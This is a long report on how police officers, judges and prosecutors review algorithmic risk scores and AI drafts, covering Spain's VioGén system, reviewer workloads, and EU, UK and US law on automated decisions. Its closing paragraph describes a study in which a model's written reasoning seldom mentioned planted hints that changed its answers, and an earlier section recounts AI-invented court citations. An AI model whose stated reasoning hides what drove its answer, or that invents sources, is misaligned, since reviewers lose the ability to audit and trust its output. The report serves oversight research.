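Officers seldom change the software's risk score. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a 2018 book about the system, puts their agreement with it at about 95 per cent, citing a 2014 source. Spanish officials gave the same figure to the New York Times, whose report The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Both figures may come from the same old source. The figure doesn't separate the scores officers raised from those they lowered, which the earlier rules allowed, or show whether the changes were right.

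The Spanish audit group Eticas also reports 95 per cent agreement with VioGén, and argues in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* that such a high rate means the decision is being left to an algorithm. Eticas had only limited data, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), which also reports critics' complaints that the more positive published studies of VioGén come from researchers who work on the tool.

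Officers who agree with the software 95 per cent of the time may be approving its scores without checking them, but the agreement rate can't prove it. If the software were right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it just as often. The officers also answer the questions that produce the score. An officer who fears for a woman's safety can choose the answer that indicates more danger whenever there is doubt, and then has no need to change the score.

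People can also make a bad score worse. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case where the software rated a woman's risk as low after she reported her husband. Officers of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, made no further enquiries and lowered the rating to "not appreciated", a level that no longer exists. Her husband later killed her. In September 2020 Spain's National Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect her properly. Today's rules would prevent officers from lowering the rating as they did.

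### What reviews found after the deaths

The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. Most women in the system have a low rating, so this doesn't show that the software was wrong more often than right. At the end of January 2026, 87,937 of 103,461 active cases were low risk and only 25 were extreme, according to ministry figures in El Periódico de Ceuta's *La protección policial por violencia de género supera los 103.000 casos activos*.

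If the ratings were unrelated to the risk of being killed, we would expect about 85 per cent of the women killed to be in the lowest group, but the share in the review was 56 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and police protection may have prevented some killings of women with higher ratings, but the ratings probably contain useful information. But they also left more than half of the women in the review with the least protection, and the human check didn't correct this in time.

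Officers get very little chance to learn from such mistakes. The ministry counts at least 247 women killed by a current or former partner after an assessment since 2007. By January 2025, about 31,000 police users had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments. That is roughly one killing for every 29,000 assessments, and the average user had completed only about 230. Less extreme errors are much more common, since 14 per cent of women rated low risk have reported further harm. But the officer who did the first assessment may not hear about it.

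The deaths have exposed gaps in the form. In January 2026, in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga, a man killed a 33-year-old woman whom the system had rated low risk, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). That month the ministry said it planned to add indicators for digital violence, attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. In El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026), one of its experts called attempted strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence when there has been physical violence. By December the ministry was preparing a new protocol based on dozens of killings and attempted killings, but Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026) reports that the next government will have to introduce it.

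Until then, an officer who learns that a man has tried to strangle his wife has an excellent reason to raise her rating. A human check is most valuable in cases like this, where the officer knows something important that the software's questions don't cover. But the officer has to recognise its importance without a prompt from the form.

### Judges and crime forecasts

American judges have often paid less attention to scores than the VioGén figure suggests. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges deciding on release before trial received a risk assessment in some cases but not others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed nearly 1,900 cases and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

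Kentucky went further and made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits, and that the number of people released rose only slightly. Neither study shows that judges caught the software's mistakes, because judges who ignore the scores also ignore the correct ones.

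Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) found something similar in the Dutch police, where they followed the introduction of crime-forecasting software for 31 months. Intelligence officers had to pass the software's forecasts to police managers but couldn't see how it had produced them. At first the officers simply relayed the forecasts. Later they began to interpret them, and eventually they replaced them with their own judgement. Managers could have acted on an officer's judgement while believing it was the software's forecast.

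Local rules also affect whether officers follow a system's advice. Selten and colleagues cite research on similar forecasting systems which found that Dutch officers treated their system as an aid, while German officers found it harder to depart from the recommendations. If the rules discourage disagreement, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of what officers think of the advice.

### Why some people defer and others don't

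Whether people catch a machine's mistakes depends partly on how much time they have to check its output. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 criminal investigators at a British agency. The investigators described enormous volumes of data and pressure to work fast, and one complained that existing tools produced many false positives. They also expected users to check what a new AI system produced, which would take up some of the time they want software to save.

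Fear of blame could make people more likely to follow the software or more likely to overrule it. A sergeant who accepts a recommendation to close Owen's case can point to the software if someone complains. If he overrules it and the investigation fails, he is responsible for the wasted hours. If a judge releases a defendant because of a low score and he commits a murder, the public may blame her anyway, so she has less reason to rely on the score. The officers in the escape-route experiment had nothing to lose by disagreeing, which may be one reason they did so more freely than Spanish police. But none of these studies isolated the effect of blame.

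What the reviewer sees also matters, because someone who gets only a score has nothing but a hunch to compare it with. In Spain, the report that goes to the court lists every risk indicator with the answer "yes", "no" or "not known". A judge who sees "not known" beside access to weapons can ask someone to find out. The Basque Country has its own questionnaire, with a score of up to 48 points, but a judge can't work out from a total of 15 what to ask next. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that judges get the result in every case and have to weigh it against their own opinion.

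People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a particular kind of object, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If people read case files in the same way, a reviewer will catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes as the software improves. The number of missed mistakes may still fall, because the software will make fewer.

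### Two hundred recommendations a day

Suppose a sergeant reviews 200 recommendations a day. If he works for seven and a half hours without a break, he has two and a quarter minutes for each one. If 2 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and he catches half of those, he approves two mistakes a day, or 440 over 220 working days.

The force could double the review time by adding a second sergeant. If the second sergeant uses the extra two and a quarter minutes to catch half the mistakes the first one missed, one a day will go through instead of two, and the force will have spent a full day of a sergeant's time to catch one more mistake. That is worthwhile if the mistake would have put an innocent man in a cell, but hard to justify if it would have closed a minor theft that nobody was likely to solve. The extra time won't help if the mistake isn't visible in the file, for example because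 a drafting tool left out a witness's remark.

The sergeant will also overrule some correct recommendations. If he overrules 1 per cent of the 196 correct ones, he adds about two mistakes, which cancel out the two he caught. At 3 per cent he adds about six, leaving eight mistakes a day where the software alone would have made four. At that rate the force would do better without him if all mistakes were equally harmful, but they rarely are. A review can be worthwhile if it prevents missed cases, even if it adds some wasted investigations.

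The force would learn very little of this from his rate of agreement with the software. A perfect reviewer would accept 98 per cent of the recommendations, and one who never opened a file would accept 100 per cent. The force can tell the two apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

It could also spend the second sergeant's day on the 50 cases closest to the software's threshold, with nine extra minutes for each. That would work well if most mistakes were in borderline cases. It wouldn't help Owen if someone in the control room had failed to count "Ryan" as a named suspect, because his score would then be nowhere near the threshold.

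### Making people decide first

The remedy with the best experimental support is to slow people down before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's answer. The forcing designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them least, which could be a problem for a police force that wants its officers to use a tool willingly. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, where the stakes are much lower than in policing.

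Mehrotra and colleagues also had everyone choose before seeing the AI's advice, and their participants still did poorly. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the procedure helped. California's race-blind charging relies on the same idea and has no published trial results so far.

A prosecutor saves little time if she has to form her own view of every case before opening the machine's recommendation. An office could limit this procedure to serious charges and a random sample of the rest. It could also use the sample to measure how often prosecutors change their minds after reading the recommendation, and whether the changes are usually for the better.

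### Planting mistakes

A force can test its reviewers by planting recommendations it knows are wrong, much as airports test screeners by adding fake weapon images to X-rays of real bags. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people searching images to keep finding targets when these became rare again. No published trial appears to have tried planted mistakes on police or prosecutors reviewing case files.

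The method would at least measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch. If the sergeant gets one planted mistake a day, he will have seen 100 after about five months. If he catches 50 of them, his true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. The extra work is trivial, but someone must withdraw each planted case before it affects a real person. The result covers only the kinds of mistake the testers thought of. A sergeant could become good at noticing when a suspect's name is missing and still overlook an invented sentence in a witness statement.

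### Keeping a record of disagreements

According to the 2018 book on VioGén, officers who disagreed with the software gave their reasons, which were meant to help improve the system. For example, if many officers raised scores because of attempted strangulation, the designers would have a sign that the form needed a question about it, and they wouldn't have to wait for reviews of killings.

There is no good evidence that recording officers' reasons for disagreeing with the machine makes them better at catching its mistakes, and a badly designed record could make them worse. If disagreeing means writing a paragraph and agreeing takes one click, a tired officer has an incentive to agree. A fairer design would also ask for a short reason in a random sample of agreements. The force would still need to track the outcomes of cases where officers agreed and cases where they disagreed, since the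 recorded reasons don't show which decisions were right.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch half of the mistakes will together catch three-quarters of them, but only if what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If both read the same misleading summary, the second may miss the same mistakes as the first. In England, a second prosecutor also let through the citation of R v J, the court decision that doesn't exist. A second reviewer is more likely to catch what the first missed if she works from the original evidence and doesn't know what the first one decided.

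Spain's protocol requires police to reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within seven days and a medium-risk case within 30 days. A low-risk case can wait up to 90 days if no court measures are in force. Unless something new happens, a woman whose risk the software has underestimated may therefore wait longest to be reassessed.

The software can also flag a case to the court as potentially lethal and recommend a further assessment there. That assessment depends on having people to do it. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the units that assess victims of gender violence were overstretched or, in some places, didn't exist yet.

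## What does the law say a person must decide?

The sergeant who reviews 200 recommendations a day may be there to make the decisions lawful as well as to catch mistakes. In Britain and the European Union, data protection law restricts significant decisions made with no meaningful human involvement. It applies one general test to very different decisions and doesn't list which decisions in a criminal case a person must make. The older law on arrest and charging comes closer to listing them.

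### An officer's own suspicion

A constable who arrests someone without a warrant must personally and genuinely suspect them, on reasonable grounds. An order from a superior isn't enough. The House of Lords held this in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), a case from Northern Ireland that English courts follow.

A machine therefore can't form the suspicion, but it can supply the grounds for it. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the Police National Computer could by itself give an officer reasonable suspicion. There seems to be no equivalent ruling on a face match. A court might treat the two differently, because a database entry usually records what another officer reported, whereas a face match only measures resemblance.

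Legislation in England and Wales likewise gives the power to charge to people, mainly custody officers and prosecutors. It doesn't specify how long they must spend on a file or forbid them to start from a machine's draft. So the law requires a person to decide, but is much less specific about how much of the thinking that person must do.

### The European ban and its exception

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police and prosecutors use personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The ban covers profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour.

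Under this broad exception, EU or national law can authorise an automated decision if that law includes appropriate safeguards, which must at least let the person obtain human intervention. Article 11 alone would not stop a national parliament from letting software charge people like Leanne with shoplifting, provided they could ask for a person to step in.

The word "solely" also creates a problem, because if any human involvement were enough, a police force could avoid the ban by having a clerk click "approve".

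### When a score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a similar problem in *C-634/21* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA reported negative information about her. When she asked about the data behind it, SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept secret how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

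The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a poor score. Since the score played a determining role, the CJEU held that calculating it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise the customer couldn't get an explanation from either party, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

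If the same reasoning applied to policing, an officer's signature wouldn't be enough to show that the officer had made the decision. A court would ask how often officers departed from the score and whether they had any real basis for doing so.

But the judgment interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which doesn't cover police investigations. The Law Enforcement Directive uses very similar words, so a court might well read them in the same way. The facts would often differ, though. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations. A police force that calculates its own scores can explain them, so the gap that worried the judges would be smaller. The judges also didn't set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes too strong. Since Brexit, British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

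### What Britain changed in 2026

Police and prosecutors in the United Kingdom come under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Originally, they could take a significant decision by machine alone only if the law required or authorised it, and they had to notify the person concerned in writing.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced those rules, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Data protection law now allows police to automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

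Police still can't automate decisions based even partly on sensitive data unless they have explicit consent or legal authority. Sensitive data includes information about health or ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone. This ban could apply even to the charging decision in an ordinary assault. Charging Ryan with actual bodily harm would depend on the fact that Owen's tooth was cracked, which is health information, and the ban isn't limited to sensitive data about the suspect.

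Police can also withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect national security. For example, software might put a suspected drug dealer on a list for closer monitoring. If telling him would defeat the purpose, the force does not have to, but a person must reconsider the decision to list him as soon as reasonably practicable.

Human review can therefore come before or after a decision takes effect. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on automated decisions in the British public sector, distinguishes between review that stops a decision from being solely automated and review that data protection law requires as a safeguard. If the decision is to detain someone, later review is a poor substitute for review beforehand, because the person may already have spent the night in a cell.

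### What counts as meaningful?

Under the Data Protection Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Predicting that someone will reoffend is profiling, so an officer who endorses such a prediction would probably need to show more thought of his own than one who accepts a warning that a form is missing.

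Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. For instance, they could require a reviewer to open the original evidence, or state that a quick look at a summary is enough.

The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance for police from the UK's data protection regulator, requires human reviewers to analyse a decision carefully and consider all the available input and output data, rather than carry out "just a token review". The guidance still refers to the rules that Parliament has replaced, but a court could find it useful in interpreting the new ones. LOTI and Shoosmiths similarly call for timely, meaningful and competent review.

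By that standard, a sergeant who sees only a score of 0.15 and the word "close" isn't meaningfully involved, because he lacks the input data. If he can open Owen's report but has only two minutes to read it, the answer is less certain, since one minute may be enough to notice that the barmaid gave a name. A reviewer also needs authority to reach a different result. A rule that he must always accept the software's advice would make his review pointless, however long he spent on it.

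In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing*, which commits forces to AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. The covenant isn't legislation and doesn't reserve particular decisions for people. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Kingdom*, a survey of AI in the courts and police, found no statute specifically on AI in criminal proceedings as of September 2025. It also reports that the CPS has committed to human oversight of its AI.

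Human involvement doesn't satisfy every legal duty. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased. Officers checked each match before acting, but the judges held that this wasn't enough to meet the force's equality duty, because people also make mistakes in identification.

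### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. It doesn't govern British police. Its strictest rule on crime prediction, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI that relies solely on profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Wiggin, a law firm, cites an example from official guidelines in which police make predictions from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

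The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is narrow. The ban doesn't cover most forecasts of where crime will happen. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25*, it also excludes software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A tool that singled out Ryan because of his age and postcode could be illegal, but one that assessed him after he had admitted the punch probably wouldn't be.

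The Act permits other risky uses under stricter rules. Annex III, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists these high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives draft examples of how the list applies to policing:

| Use of AI | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Scoring a detained young suspect's risk of reoffending | High-risk |
| Assessing the risk to a victim of domestic violence | High-risk |
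| Judging a witness's credibility from the consistency of statements | High-risk |
| Identifying possible suspects from witness descriptions and personal data | High-risk |
| Sorting earlier convictions and reports into a file for a risk assessment | On the list, but exempt as preparatory work |
| Linking similar crimes to one another | Not on the list |
| Case management | Not on the list |
| Detecting speeding or phone use at the wheel | Not on the list |

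The list doesn't include screening or charging as such, but it does include AI that sets priorities for emergency calls. So software that decides how quickly an officer reaches Owen is high-risk, but software that decides the next morning whether a detective takes his case may not be.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a human reviewer. A tool on the high-risk list can qualify for an exemption if it does only narrow or preparatory work, but never if it profiles people. The guidelines also treat connected tools as one system if their combined output influences a decision. A case-file tool that builds a timeline might be exempt, but not if the same system also judges whether a witness is believable.

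Charging software is harder to classify. The list covers AI that helps a "judicial authority" apply the law to facts, which is much of what drafting a charge involves. But prosecutors may not count as one. Under the Commission's draft, this depends on their independence and on what they use the software for. The draft cites the CJEU's rulings on European arrest warrants, in which the court found that German prosecutors weren't independent enough of the government and, in 2020, reached a similar conclusion about Dutch ones. The same drafting tool could therefore be high-risk in one country and not in another.

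### Human oversight, from December 2027

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Separately, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

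Spain's rule that officers can't lower a VioGén risk level could conflict with Article 14. The rule protects women from careless downgrades, but it also stops officers from reversing a score that is plainly too high. Article 14 applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which may allow such a rule.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an officer who understands automation bias may still be prone to it with only two minutes for each case.

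The Act is more specific about what a person must do in face searches. Police who search recorded footage may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match. At least two competent people must also verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for police as disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, both people may be comparing the same two faces.

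None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them until 2 December 2027. Its preamble, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems in use before the new date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. VioGén could therefore run until August 2030 without meeting the oversight duty, if it counts as an AI system under the Act and Spain does not significantly change its design.

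A Dutch police advisory board has found that police AI lacks a clear legal framework. The European rules leave much for a Dutch force to work out. It can look up whether a reoffending score is high-risk, but neither Article 11 nor the AI Act specifies whether software may close a burglary case.

### The United States

Americans have no general federal right to a human decision. The Constitution requires a factual basis for arrests and, at some stages, an independent decision-maker. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Supreme Court held that whoever issues an arrest warrant must be neutral, detached from the police and capable of judging probable cause. The Court allowed court clerks with no legal training to issue warrants for minor offences. It was considering human officials, and no court appears to have accepted software in their place, though a software company could argue that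 its product is at least as capable as a clerk.

Software can help establish probable cause, as an informant can. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a trained dog's signal could justify searching a truck if there was good evidence that the dog was reliable, and that the defendant could dispute that evidence. A court could treat a face match similarly, but police would then need evidence of how often such matches are right under comparable conditions.

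A prosecutor's decision to charge isn't enough to keep someone in custody for long after an arrest without a warrant. Under *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), a judge or magistrate must promptly find probable cause, and in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991) the Supreme Court set 48 hours as the normal limit. Serious federal charges also need approval from a grand jury, a panel of citizens, although the Constitution doesn't require states to use one. Both checks concern whether there is enough evidence, and neither requires the prosecutor to have personally weighed whether a charge is worthwhile.

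Utah and California have laws on how police use AI to write reports, but neither law reserves the charging decision for a person. Utah's 2025 law requires a report written partly or wholly by generative AI to carry a notice disclosing this, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true, and the department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. The department must also record who used the software and which footage the software drew on. If "came at me" became "approached" in the final report, a prosecutor in California could use these records to check whether the software or the officer changed the wording.

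### A closed burglary case

Suppose someone breaks into Nadia's flat and takes a laptop and her late mother's ring. A screening tool gives the case a low score, and the police close it without anyone reading the report. In England and Wales this would go against the College of Policing's guidance on residential burglary, but would it break data protection law?

The closure of Nadia's case is probably a decision about her. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, guidance on the general data protection rules, defines "decision" broadly. Nobody was involved, so the decision was solely automated. It is unclear whether it had an adverse effect on Nadia that was either legal or "similarly significant". Neither a British court nor the CJEU appears to have decided this for a victim whose case the police closed.

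A force could argue that nothing has changed in law. Nadia still owns the ring, can still claim on her insurance, and had no general right to a full investigation. It could add that low-scoring cases hardly ever succeed, as Kent's random check found for minor assaults.

But the few victims whose cases the police could have solved would lose a great deal, and the Act doesn't make clear whether to judge the effect by the average case or by what one person stood to lose. Nadia can also cite the SCHUFA judgment, in which the CJEU accepted that a score which usually leads to the refusal of a loan significantly affects the applicant. A loan applicant can at least try another bank, but Nadia can't take her burglary to another police force. That argument seems strong when the closure ends any realistic chance of an investigation, though it would be weaker if the stolen item had little value.

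The EU wording may be slightly more favourable to her. Article 11 covers a decision that "significantly affects" someone, without the word "similarly", so she wouldn't have to show that her loss was comparable to a legal effect.

If the closure counts as significant, a British force can still automate it but must tell Nadia and let her ask for a person to reconsider it. The force would struggle to claim that doing so might prejudice an investigation it had just abandoned. In the EU, a national law would have to authorise the automated closure. If the closure doesn't count as significant, she gets none of these protections. An American victim would have even less to rely on. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the Supreme Court stated that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether someone else is prosecuted.

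### A score that rules out diversion

Leanne's position would be stronger. Suppose her local force runs a programme like Durham's, which lets people avoid prosecution, and the force admits only people its software rates as moderate risk. The software rates her high. A custody officer signs the form, but under the rules he has nothing to decide.

Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score is the decision, and the officer's signature looks like a token gesture under British law too. The effect on Leanne is much easier to show than the effect on Nadia, because Leanne now faces a prosecution and possibly a criminal record. Before 2026, a British force would have needed legal authority to automate this decision. Now it may need only to provide the safeguards, unless the score uses sensitive data, as it easily could in a programme for people with addictions.

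She can also argue from English public law. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords held that a public body can follow a general policy but must be willing to listen to someone with something new to say. A cut-off that allowed no exceptions could therefore be unlawful even if the score were accurate.

In the EU, the AI Act's ban probably wouldn't apply, because the police arrested Leanne over specific, verifiable conduct. Her case is close to the Commission's example of a reoffending score for detained young people, which the Commission classes as high-risk even though officials take the final decision. American law offers only a rough parallel. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a reoffending score at sentencing but not treat it as the deciding factor. That ruling doesn't bind a prosecutor choosing whom to divert.

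The force could avoid much of the difficulty by letting officers admit people with a high score and giving officers the information to judge when to do so. If officers never made an exception, a court might still doubt that they were really free to make one.

### A charge approved in thirty seconds

Suppose a language model drafts a charge of actual bodily harm against Ryan, with reasons, and the prosecutor approves the draft thirty seconds after opening it. A charge has an adverse legal effect, so the only question under data protection law is whether she was meaningfully involved in the decision.

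Neither British nor EU law sets a minimum time. If she had already spent an hour reading the file and decided on that charge, thirty seconds would be enough to confirm that the draft matched her decision. If she hadn't seen the file, she could have read about 120 words in thirty seconds at an ordinary pace. That might cover the model's conclusion, but not Ryan's claim of self-defence, the barmaid's statement and the dentist's report as well.

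In the second situation, the charge looks solely automated even though the prosecutor signed it. It depends on Owen's dental injury, which is sensitive data, so the British ban on automated decisions using such data would apply, and the ordinary power to charge may not count as legal authority for a machine to do it. If the charge were for taking £19 of food, with no sensitive data in the file, the ban wouldn't apply, but the prosecutor would still have failed to apply the charging test herself.

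An American prosecutor could approve the same draft just as quickly without breaching any general rule on automated decisions, provided there was probable cause. In Britain, whether the charge was lawful could depend on what the prosecutor read before she opened the draft. The CPS could prove what she had read only if its software recorded which documents she opened and when.

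## Who answers for the decision, and can it be challenged?

Suppose a control-room worker doesn't count "Ryan" as a named suspect, the software scores Owen's case at 0.15, and the police close it. Owen may want to know who is responsible, how the decision was made and whether anyone can change it. A police force can do well on one of these and badly on the others. After the ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters, the chief constable of West Midlands Police retired, but his force had at first blamed the wrong software, and the teams had played the match before he left. Kent's formula is published, so anyone who has the eight answers can work out Owen's score, but knowing the score won't reopen his case.

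### The officer, the force, the prosecutor and the supplier

In England and Wales, an officer who puts a false statement in a case file can face misconduct proceedings, and a criminal charge if they were dishonest. A supervisor who knowingly or carelessly approves the statement can also face misconduct proceedings. If police unlawfully arrest the wrong man, he normally sues the chief constable, who is liable under the Police Act 1996 for what officers do on duty.

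Prosecutors owe duties to the court, and the High Court can enforce them. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), it used that power against lawyers who had cited nonexistent court decisions in two civil cases, and referred them to their regulators. Suspects have much less power over prosecutors. The Court of Appeal held in *Elguzouli-Daf v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1995) that the CPS generally owes them no duty of care, and a claim for malicious prosecution requires proof of malice. American prosecutors have even more protection. Under *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), nobody can sue them for damages under federal civil rights law over the decision to charge. This may be one reason Angela Lipps sued the city of Fargo and its detective.

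The supplier is the hardest for Ryan to hold to account, because its contract is with the police. But the force can't pass its own duties to the supplier, even when it can't inspect the tool it bought. In the *Bridges* case on live facial recognition, the manufacturer kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal found that understandable, but held that it didn't excuse South Wales Police from finding out whether the software was biased.

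### Misconduct by accident

In October 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, wrote to police chiefs about officers who use AI in good faith to speed up a task, then face investigation and possible dismissal because they didn't know what their force allowed. The IOPC's director general, Rachel Watson, said it would be concerning if some forces still had no AI policy, and asked for training in how to apply AI rather than general awareness of it. Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* reports that Watson also told the Financial Times that misuse could cause trials to collapse.

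The scale of the problem is unknown. Besides its own two investigations, the IOPC knows of others that forces have handled or completed themselves without referring them to it. Watson suggested that some forces may be unsure which allegations to refer, and advised them to refer an allegation if in doubt.

Clearer policies would help officers who don't know the rules, but they could make things worse for officers who can't follow them. Suppose a force's policy clearly states that officers are personally responsible for checking everything the software produces. The sergeant with 200 recommendations a day still has only about two minutes for each, and under the policy he is to blame for any mistake he misses. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest the accident takes the blame,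 which protects the system and its designers.

It would be fairer to hold each person responsible for what they could have prevented. In the barmaid's statement, for example, the software invented a sentence saying that Owen was standing with his arms at his sides. If the officer had the recording and the time to play it, the mistake is largely his. If his supervisor expected ten statements an hour, the supervisor shares the blame, and so does the force if it bought the tool without testing it. If the supplier knew that the software tended to invent descriptions and said nothing, the supplier bears most of the blame. In practice the officer is the easiest to discipline, because his name is on the statement.

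### Two more cases that didn't exist

Blaming the last person to check is fairer in a case the High Court ruled on in July 2026, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026). Two people were appealing against extradition to Romania. In June 2025 the CPS, acting for the Romanian courts, filed a document that relied on two nonexistent decisions, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. A barrister instructed by the CPS repeated them in a second document nine days later. A judge gave permission to appeal without anyone noticing the mistake. Lawyers on both sides discovered it only in early February 2026, when they could not find the cases.

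The CPS told the court that AI had probably produced the citations, but that the reviewing lawyer's failure to check them was the critical mistake. It reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problem. In its explanation, the CPS wrongly said that the appellants' lawyers had spotted the error first, when its own junior barrister had raised it shortly before them. The CPS apologised again in June.

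Mr Justice Sweeting dismissed both appeals under ordinary extradition law. He accepted the apology and found that the false citations had made no difference, because the lawyers had discovered them before the hearing. He added that AI might be necessary and beneficial in legal work, but that the episode showed the risk of using it without proper oversight.

The ruling is narrower than some readers have thought. It didn't involve a decision to charge anyone, and it leaves open what a court would do if a prosecutor relied on an AI summary that misdescribed the evidence. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's commentary, *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026), attributes to the court concerns about AI summaries of evidence and a principle that officials can't delegate their decisions, but neither appears in the judgment.

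Blaming the reviewing lawyer seems reasonable here, because the CPS lawyer could have looked up the two citations in a few minutes. But nine months after the lawyer filed the document, the CPS could say only that AI was the "likely" source.

### What someone would need to reconstruct a decision

Irwin Mitchell's practical advice is sounder than its account of the case. The firm recommends recording whether anyone used AI, what for, and how they checked the result. A reviewer would need rather more than that to reconstruct a particular decision, and the inter-American principles for prosecutors already list much of it.

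1. *The input.* This means the exact material the software received, including the user's instructions.
2. *The version.* Suppliers change their models often, and a force can also change settings such as Kent's 0.5 threshold. A reviewer who tests this year's version may get a different answer from the one that closed Owen's case.
3. *The output.* The record should keep the original text or score, because the same language model can give different answers to the same question.
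4. *The human changes.* The first draft, which California already makes police keep, shows which words the officer changed.
5. *The reasons.* The person who decided should record why, at the time, and which documents they had opened.

In Owen's case, the first item would be enough to find the mistake, because the record would show "no" beside "named suspect" and a report containing the name Ryan.

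Asking a language model afterwards why it recommended a charge doesn't fill a gap in this record, because the model has no stored account of how it reached its answer. It takes the file and the earlier answer as input and generates a plausible explanation, much as it would for someone else's answer. The explanation may be a good legal argument and still be unrelated to what produced the recommendation.

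Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, because the answer can depend on it, but it may leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average. That model is long out of date, but a reviewer who suspects that Leanne's name influenced a recommendation would still learn more by changing the name and running the file again several times than by reading the model's reasoning.

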